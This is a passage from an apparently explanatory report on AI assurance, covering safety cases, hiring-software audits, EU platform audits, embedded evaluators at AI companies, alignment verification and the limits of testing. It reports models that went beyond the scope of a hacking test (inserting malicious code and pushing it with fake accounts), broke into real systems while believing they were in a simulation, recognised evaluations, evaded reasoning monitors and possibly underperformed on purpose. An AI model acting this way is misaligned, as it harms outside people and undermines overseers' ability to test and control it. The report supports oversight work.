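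- In the seeded-error test, each reviewer missed at most two of 61 errors, so the team catches at least 90 per cent.
- The override worked in all 299 trials, so it fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

In the worst case that this evidence allows, the number of wrongly suspended claimants per day is

63 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 6.9

The claim only just holds. Each of the three results has a confidence level of at least 95 per cent, but any of them could be wrong, so the guaranteed confidence that all three are right is only 85 per cent. If the reviewers caught 60 per cent of errors instead of 90, the same calculation would give about 26 claimants a day, and the safety case would fail.

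An assessor should examine the assumptions most closely. The seeded errors may have been easier to spot than real ones, and the results may no longer apply after an update or a rise in the caseload. A safety case can also be logical but omit the most important harm. The claim here leaves out people who were entitled to their benefit but never applied because they feared an investigation.

Vehicle regulators have not settled who counts as a road user either. At the UN forum's expert meeting in May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to discuss the proposal further.

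### Who chooses the test

Critics of safety cases object that the maker chooses the claim, the argument and the tests. A carmaker could run thousands of simulations of situations its system handles well and few of those it handles poorly. Assessors who see only the finished argument may not notice what is missing, especially if the maker understands the system far better than they do.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The manufacturer selects the relevant test scenarios from a fixed list, but the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand additional scenarios. The list includes overriding the system from outside the car and from inside it. In another test, the car has to stop for a small object in up to eight places, such as behind a curve or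 just past the top of a ramp.

Even here the maker has considerable influence, because it specifies the "smallest relevant object" for the test. The regulation defines this as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a system can't detect a crawling toddler, the maker could declare a larger object and pass. An authority can prevent this by adding scenarios, but only if it notices the problem.

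Makers know fixed tests in advance and can design a system to pass them without making it safer in other situations. Fixed tests also work best in a small, slow environment like a car park. On public roads, a maker that has to search for dangerous situations and defend its search may find more of them than a regulator with a standard list. This approach requires a regulator with the expertise and time to run its own tests.

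Monitoring a system in service provides a further check, because real traffic isn't limited to the scenarios the maker chose. It can also produce evidence that no test programme could collect in a reasonable time. Suppose competent drivers cause one serious injury every 10 million kilometres. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated system does at least as well, its cars would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without causing any. A hundred test cars that each cover 300 kilometres a day would need 1,000 days. A fleet of 5,000 cars in service would need only 20 days, but the public would be sharing the road with the system before its safety had been shown.

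A gradual release would limit that risk. The authority could approve 100 cars first and allow more only as the record grows, much as the EU until recently capped every type of fully automated vehicle at 1,500 registrations a year. A major software update complicates this, because the kilometres driven with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. The maker then has to argue that the earlier record still applies, and the authority has to decide whether to accept that argument or reduce the fleet until the new version has its own record.

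## Auditing systems already in use

An automated vehicle's record in traffic protects other road users only if someone outside the company examines it. The benefits software also needs outside examination after its launch.

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish internal audits, which an organisation's own staff carry out, from external ones. Internal audits can find faults early, but organisations do them in different ways and rarely publish the results, so outsiders tend not to trust them. External audits are more credible, but if they start only after release, they may come too late for people the system has already harmed.

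### What an audit needs

An audit needs criteria, access to evidence, an independent auditor, a finding, and a consequence if the finding is bad. Suppose someone audits the benefits agency after its first year and one of these is missing:

- Without criteria, the auditor can describe how the reviewers handle flags but can't say whether they do it well enough.
- An auditor with no access to the payment records has to take the agency's word that claimants got their money after an override.
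- If the agency picks and pays the auditor, and can pick another next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.
- A report of 200 pages of observations with no finding lets the minister and the claimants' lawyers each quote the pages they like.
- If no consequence follows, the agency can accept that its reviewers miss 40 per cent of wrong flags and carry on as before.

### New York City's law on hiring software

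New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of software that employers use to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. The law specifies the audit calculation precisely, but enforcement has been weak. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls the law the most developed audit mandate among the American and European laws it discusses.

Since 5 July 2023, employers have been allowed to use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days in advance, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains.

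The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group of applicants:

*impact ratio* = *group's selection rate* / *highest selection rate of any group*

The rules require this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose the software screens 500 applicants for interviews:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
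| White women | 150 | 54 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.75 |
| Black women | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.50 |

Comparing groups by race and sex together shows that the software selects Black women half as often as white men. If the auditor compared only men and women, the women's ratio would be 0.87, which looks fairly harmless.

Two auditors with this table will calculate the same ratios. But the law sets no minimum ratio and, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* points out, does not require anyone to act on a disparity. The employer could publish the 0.50 ratio and keep using the software. An applicant might still use the figure in a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

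The ratio also measures only one kind of fault. Software that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1.00 for every large group but would be useless for finding good candidates.

Auditors can also disagree about what to measure. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. If the recruiters looked through the rejected applications and invited another eight Black women, the ratio for Black women would be 0.50 for the software but 0.90 for the whole process, and both figures would be correct. The rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

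Poor data can also limit these audits. For *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) drew on published audits and their own work at the audit firm Eticas. They list data reliability and coverage of demographic groups among the issues that other cities should address before copying the law. If many applicants don't state their race, for example, the auditor can't place them in any row of the table.

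### Why so few employers published an audit

Employers published only nineteen audits linked to the law in its first six months. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) then searched for audits systematically. Their student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 per cent had published an audit.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used hiring software at all, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The law applies only where software "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score and the interview 30 per cent each can therefore conclude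 that it needs no audit.

Nobody outside the company can see those weights, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is complying with the law or breaking it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Employers with poor ratios also have the most reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, so the published audits probably make the software in use look better than it is.

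Enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the department had found one. The department took in complaints inconsistently and did little to look for breaches itself, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

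Relying on complaints works badly here because applicants who never received a notice don't know that software rejected them. Employers who ignore the law entirely are therefore the least likely to attract complaints.

Fines under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) start at $500 and rise to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. An employer that used unaudited software on 250 days could owe $374,000, which is probably more than an audit would have cost. But if the city caught only one such employer in 17, the average fine across all of them would be $22,000.

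A better version of the law would require every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement, with reasons, that it uses no covered software. The department could then check a random sample of the statements. Honest employers would have some extra paperwork, but the department would no longer depend on applicants to find the software.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

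Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission, rather than the company, decides which services must be audited. It designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 37 requires each of them to have an independent audit at least once a year.

The platforms choose and pay their auditors. To limit the conflict of interest, the law bans fees that depend on the result. It also excludes firms that have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, and it bars auditors from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, but an auditor still has a commercial reason to keep the client for the full ten years.

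An auditor's opinion must be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out or why it won't. New York employers have no comparable duty.

The Digital Services Act's criteria are less precise than New York's. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has published a contact point or given users a way to complain. But Article 35 also requires platforms to reduce serious risks, such as those to elections or children, through measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and the law doesn't define how large a reduction in harmful content would count as effective.

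An auditor who lacks such a benchmark can adopt the platform's own definition, but then the platform helps set its own test. The auditor can also invent a benchmark, but another auditor might choose a different one and reach the opposite opinion. Or the auditor can give no opinion on that duty, which Article 37 permits if the report explains why. That is the most honest answer where no benchmark exists, but it leaves the public with no finding on the duties that matter most.

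### What each level of access can reveal

Article 37 entitles auditors to all relevant data, entry to the platform's premises and answers to their questions. Most AI auditors have had much less access. The table shows how much access matters, with the benefits agency as an example.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit fictitious claims and see which ones the software flags | A fault that affects few claimants |
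| Internal documents | Read error reports, staffing plans and complaints | Anything that nobody wrote down |
| The program or model itself | Replay old cases and test earlier versions | How the reviewers use the flags |
| Staff and premises | Watch reviewers at work and ask whether managers press them to approve | Problems that staff don't know about or are afraid to mention |

Suppose the software always flags claimants from ten of the country's 20,000 postcodes. An auditor who submits 1,000 claims with random postcodes has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten, and even then might not notice the pattern. Someone who can read the program could find the list in an afternoon.

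Large AI models contain no such list, but access to them is still useful. For a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), this included the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works on a problem. An outsider who sees only the final answer can't tell whether that text contained a plan to deceive the user.

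The timing of an audit matters as much as its depth. Evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Tests of the finished model also do not show whether the developer monitors all its internal uses of the model, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

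### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic started with METR, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

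OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls embedded assessors. Their tasks differ considerably:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
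- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides each request for more access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no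 standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

Talking to employees matters because they know which documents to ask for. An auditor at the benefits agency might study the flags for weeks without learning that the reviewers had stopped opening attachments, which any reviewer could have mentioned.

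Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right. Four capable teams can learn a good deal from training records and unreleased models, but being allowed to speak only to approved colleagues is hardly normal access for an employee.

### Independence without a fee

METR took no payment for its latest assessment at Anthropic, although Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Both are more financially independent than the auditors that platforms and New York employers pay.

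METR's ties to AI companies are social as well as financial. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet an accountant's standard of independence. The more serious objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

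A critical report may itself be a sanction, and a company that expelled its evaluators might attract suspicion, but only while the public is paying attention. An evaluator also has a reason to avoid a quarrel over a minor finding, because it might lose access to the next model.

### Claims an evaluator can check

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. An audit would therefore lack criteria, one of the items in the list above.

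Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's own safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. One of OpenAI's claims is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would refute this claim. Verifying it is much harder, because an evaluator who finds no attempts must also show that the monitoring would have caught them. Apollo therefore examines a separate claim that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

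This method gives evaluators something definite to test, but the developer helps decide what to claim. The benefits agency could claim that its reviewers never ignore a landlord's letter, and make no claim about how many wrong flags they miss. An outside body should therefore decide which claims a company has to make.

### Who may redact or delay the findings

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence secret. An audit report might describe an unfixed security flaw or help a competitor copy a training method. Auditing arrangements differ in how much the company can remove from the report and in who sees the full version.

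| Audit | What the company can keep out | What the auditor can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information, but Anthropic can't veto publication | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, on request, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions limit the conclusions |
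| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, on request, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
| Large platforms under Article 37 | Confidential or security-sensitive information in the published version | The Commission and the national regulator receive the full report |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

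OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. The principles it published in September include time to fix problems before a report appears, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often allow such a period so that attackers can't use a flaw before the company repairs it. The case for delay is weaker when people are relying on monitoring that assessors have found doesn't work. A fixed maximum would keep the delay from becoming indefinite.

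METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers progress faster.

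METR could publish its main conclusions freely and list what it had to leave out, which is far better than a silent redaction that makes thin evidence look complete. But another competent assessor can't check METR's judgment from the published report, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence allowed several interpretations. Giving the full version to a second evaluator or a regulator would allow that check without revealing anything to competitors. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it still belongs to the organisation under review.

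### Pledges and legal powers

In September 2026, leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its embedded assessments fulfill its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by ignoring it.

The European Commission has had legal powers over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through a programming interface or its source code, and restrict the model's sale in the EU. It can do the evaluation itself or use independent experts. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever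 is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

These powers let the Commission penalize companies, which the embedded evaluators cannot do. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts a company's tests of unreleased models outside these powers. If they are right, the Commission could fine a company over a released model but not over an attack by a model still in development. Only the embedded evaluators would then observe development from inside the company, and they work there with its permission.

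## Testing alignment with human values

Even an evaluator who can read a company's training records and question its models for weeks has to know what would count as an aligned system. In 2019 IEEE asked for systems that "provably" align with society's well-being. That could have several meanings, which require very different evidence. The table lists four of these meanings from strongest to weakest, using the benefits agency's software as the example.

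| What "verified" means | Example of a claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the system always acts on human values | It always treats claimants as people would want | Nobody has written those values in a form that a proof can use |
| Proof that it meets a written specification | It never suspends a disability payment | The specification may leave out something important |
| Statistical evidence of its behaviour | Fewer than one in 100 of its letters mislead the claimant | The system may behave differently in real use |
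| Evidence about how its makers built it | They checked the training data and fixed the faults they found | Careful work can still produce a bad system |

### When a few questions are enough

Even the strongest kind of verification is possible in a simplified world. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) set out to design a "driver's test" for machines, a short list of questions that shows whether a given system shares a person's values. They call a system aligned if, from every starting situation, its choices are as good as the best possible ones, judged by the person's values. A looser version allows a shortfall of up to a fixed amount, ε.

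They assume that values are a weighted sum of known features, and that the system rationally picks whatever scores highest by its own weights. Suppose the benefits software can run at three settings, which differ in two features:

| Setting | Mistaken payments per day | Wrong suspensions per day |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | €20,000 | 50 |
| Middle | €60,000 | 20 |
| Lenient | €160,000 | 10 |

Parliament has decided that one wrong suspension is as bad as €3,000 in mistaken payments. On that scale the strict setting does €170,000 of harm a day, the middle one €120,000 and the lenient one €190,000, so parliament wants the middle setting.

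The tester doesn't know how the software weighs the two harms. Call its weight on each euro *a* and its weight on each wrong suspension *b*. The tester asks it two questions:

- Does it prefer the middle setting to the strict one? If so, 60,000*a* + 20*b* is less than 20,000*a* + 50*b*, which means that *b* is more than about 1,333*a*.
- Does it prefer the middle setting to the lenient one? If so, 60,000*a* + 20*b* is less than 160,000*a* + 10*b*, which means that *b* is less than 10,000*a*.

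Both can be true only if *a* is positive, so software that passes must treat both features as harmful. It must also value a wrong suspension at between €1,333 and €10,000. The tester never learns the exact figure but doesn't need it, because the middle setting is best throughout that range.

Brown and colleagues prove that such tests exist whenever their assumptions hold and the tester can ask about the system's weights, its scores for particular situations, its estimates of long-run value, or its preferences between courses of action. In one example, a robot has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. The tester can verify any such robot with two preference questions: whether it would rather reach the goal than keep wandering over land, and whether it prefers land to water.

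The verdict covers only the choices the tester designed the questions for. Suppose an update adds a fourth setting, with €95,000 in mistaken payments and 12 wrong suspensions. By parliament's values it does €131,000 of harm, so the middle setting is still better. But software that counts a wrong suspension as €9,000 of harm would have passed the original test and would now switch to the new setting. Brown and colleagues show that two tests could cover an endless range of environments, but only if the tester can build any environment and see everything the system would do in it.

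The test also requires the system's answers to be true, which is a harder condition to meet outside the simplified world. Software that had learned which answers pass the test could give them regardless of its weights. Watching its actions can't fully replace questioning it, because it might act differently the next time it is in the same situation. Brown and colleagues therefore conclude that a tester who sees only actions can never verify exact alignment.

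People also rarely know how much weight they give each of their values. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built alignment tests from people's choices between pairs of manoeuvres. With simulated people, the best tests were always right, and one needed only six questions. With preferences from real people, a pilot test was right 72 per cent of the time. A legal test with that error rate would be hard to defend.

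### What a proof can cover

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that seems to rule out any proof of alignment. According to Rice's theorem, no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

To see why, suppose the inspectorate had a checker that could tell, for any program, whether it would ever suspend a disability payment. Someone gives it a program that runs a calculation and, if the calculation ever ends, suspends a disability payment. The checker's answer would also settle whether the calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can work this out for every calculation, so the checker cannot exist.

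The theorem is about *every possible* program, so it doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program, especially one whose makers designed it with a proof in mind. The inspectorate could refuse to approve software unless the provider submits a proof that it meets the specification. This rule would reject some safe programs because nobody had found a proof for them, but it would not approve a program that broke the specification.

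Until recently, such a rule would have been too expensive for most software. Verifying one small operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs will finish without crashing or misusing memory.

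The inspectorate would not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones.

As proofs become easier to produce, the main obstacle is the specification. A provider could prove that its software never suspends a payment marked as a disability payment, but the software may still suspend a disability payment if a clerk has entered the wrong code. "Never suspend a claimant who is entitled to the money" is closer to what people want, but no proof about the software alone can establish it, because entitlement may depend on facts outside the software, such as whether a couple still lives together. Nobody has a formal specification of acting on human values, which a proof of alignment would need.

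For AI agents, proofs are most useful for the code around the model. A provider might prove that the software checking an agent's actions will always block an email to a contractor after the agent has opened a medical file, but it couldn't prove in the same way that the agent's other emails are considerate.

### Whose values

Brown and colleagues' test needs someone to supply the right answers. In the example, parliament did so by valuing a wrong suspension at €3,000. A taxpayers' association that valued it at €1,000 would want the strict setting, and a claimants' group that valued it at €12,000 would want the lenient one. Software that chose the middle setting would be aligned with parliament but not with either group.

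Averaging the three figures gives about €5,300, which also favours the middle setting. But the claimants' group could get the lenient setting by claiming to value a wrong suspension at €50,000, which would raise the average to €18,000. Using the median would remove the incentive to exaggerate, although someone would still have to decide who may submit a figure.

The law usually avoids this problem by testing narrower duties that a legislature has already adopted, such as duties not to discriminate, to keep products safe and to obey particular laws. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* follows this approach. It uses the seven principles of the 2019 ethics guidelines as headings and adds quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. It then splits these eleven requirements into smaller ones and lists ways to check each, but accepts that other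 assessors might divide them differently.

These duties cover less than alignment does. The agency's software could meet all of them and still send claimants letters that are lawful and accurate but needlessly frightening.

Even a narrow duty can contain a choice between values. Suppose the law requires benefits software to treat younger and older claimants fairly, and a program, less accurate than the agency's, produces these results:

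| | Younger claimants | Older claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| No longer eligible | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 80 |
| Wrong flags | 40 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of eligible claimants flagged | 5% (40 of 800) | 2.2% (20 of 900) |

The provider can correctly say that the program is fair because a flag is equally reliable for both groups, and a younger claimant can correctly answer that eligible younger people are more than twice as likely to be flagged by mistake.

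The provider can't fix this with a small adjustment to the program. If the program still finds 80 per cent of ineligible people in each group, giving eligible people in both groups the same risk of being flagged would mean wrongly flagging 45 older claimants instead of 20. Only 64 per cent of the flags on older claimants would then be correct. The provider could satisfy both measures by finding only about 36 per cent of ineligible younger claimants, but the program would still find 80 per cent of the older ones, which would be a new inequality. The measures conflict because the two groups have different shares of ineligible people and the program makes mistakes.

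New York's rules on hiring software use a third measure, the rate at which the software selects people. By that measure, this program flags younger claimants twice as often as older ones. An assessor can test the program against any of the three measures, but only after the lawmaker has chosen one.

### A developer's own specification

General-purpose AI models do so many kinds of work that no statute lists how they should behave in each. Some developers publish their own descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which assessors can compare with what the models do.

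OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance because more capable models need judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. Models still have to stay within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

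This makes sense for the people who use a model but makes the assessor's work harder. Suppose the benefits agency has an AI agent that writes to claimants. Two assessors would agree on whether it followed the rule "Every letter about a suspension shall give the deadline for objecting," but they might disagree on whether a blunt letter shows care. However, if a claimant writes back that she is about to be evicted, the rule doesn't help, while an agent that cares about her might refer the case to a reviewer at once.

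Before using such a value as a legal criterion, a regulator could measure how much verdicts depend on the assessor by having two assessors judge the same 200 letters separately. If each passes 90 per cent of them, they will agree on about 82 per cent even if they choose at random, so only a much higher figure would show that they are applying the same criterion. Publishing decided examples might help assessors judge consistently, as court judgments do for open standards.

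A developer that can rewrite its specification can reclassify a past breach as intended behaviour, so a law that relied on a specification would have to specify which version applies. Even a model that follows the Model Spec perfectly does what OpenAI wants, which may not be what the public wants.

### When a test is evidence about real use

Most of the direct evidence about how AI models behave comes from testing them. Under the sampling rule used in the override test, if a system completes 299 trials without failing, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. This conclusion applies to a model's conduct in real use only if the test cases resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

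The first condition can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a tenth of real cases involve separated couples, and the model mishandles 30 per cent of those but no other cases. Its true failure rate is 3 per cent, yet a test that included no separated couples would show no failures.

The second condition fails if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose it recognises a share *q* of the tests and never misbehaves in those. The tests then tell the assessor only that

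*failure rate in real use* < *limit from the tests* / (1 − *q*)

If testing puts an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate in tests, a model that recognises half of its tests could have a real failure rate of almost 2 per cent. At 90 per cent recognition the figure is 10 per cent, and at 99 per cent the tests can't rule out any failure rate. Running more tests lowers the limit, but it doesn't help an assessor who has no idea of *q*, the share of tests the model recognises.

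Models' recognition of tests appears to be increasing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored about the same as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. But the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, describes more signs that it knew it was being evaluated, so the same score is weaker evidence of alignment than it was for the older model. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), OpenAI also reports that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Assessors who estimate *q* by reading the same reasoning may therefore estimate it too low.

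In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested several models' hacking skills on simulated networks, with a result that can be read in two ways. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into an unrelated developer's project and used fake accounts to press for approval.

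Newer models did far less of this. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, but the institute can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised the test. Only better training would make the models safer in ordinary use.

The nine runs out of 43 don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the institute deliberately allowed internet access and the models ran without the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking.

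Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when evaluators told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, it was online, and it broke into real systems. A model that mistakes the real world for a test may do things it would otherwise avoid. The formula above omits this risk because it assumes perfect behaviour in every test the model recognises.

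An assessor can make a model less likely to recognise tests by building them from real requests, with the claimants' details changed. The assessor can also compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in a random sample of logged work. A much higher rate in the logged work would suggest that the tests are unrepresentative or that the model recognises them. Neither method would reliably catch a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises.

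Training can also make a test unreliable. Cotra notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Testers can address this by withholding some test cases from the developer, though a model trained on similar cases may still have an advantage.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

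No single test settles whether a model is aligned, so Anthropic combines several kinds of evidence. It first tried this in a pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered what the model could do, how it behaved and which safeguards limited it. They concluded that the risk of its contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low but not completely negligible. They called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because they weren't arguing that the risk had reached a level fixed in advance. The report therefore lacked the pass-or-fail threshold that a testable duty requires by definition.

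The August 2026 version claims it is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and is unknown to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with the company's experience of earlier models and of training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Much of this is the weakest kind of evidence in the table at the start of this section, because it concerns how models are made. It is still useful, since a model can't change its training history by recognising a test. But if nobody yet understands which kinds of training produce hidden misalignment, finding no problems in a model's training history can't rule it out.

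Anthropic says in the report's limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the overall rating for this kind of risk had risen from "very low" to "low".

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) later agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's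 monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access that METR's staff later received. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different part of Anthropic's previous report, about the risk that its models could automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

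The legal effect of such a verdict would depend on how the duty was worded. METR's best guess would support the company if the law required the risk to be low, but on the same facts the company would fail a duty to *demonstrate* that its models are aligned. The second duty is better for the public, because the company controls most of the evidence and can produce more.

An argument based on a model's limited capabilities also stops holding when those capabilities grow. A regulator that accepted such an argument could approve a model on the condition that it fails certain tasks, such as long hacking tasks, and let the approval lapse once a model succeeds at them. Capabilities are usually easier to test than values, because one success proves that a model can do something. A failure is weaker evidence, since a model might do badly on purpose. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility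 that its models have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, so the regulator would also need evidence that the model performed as well as it could.

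## Human judgment over weapons

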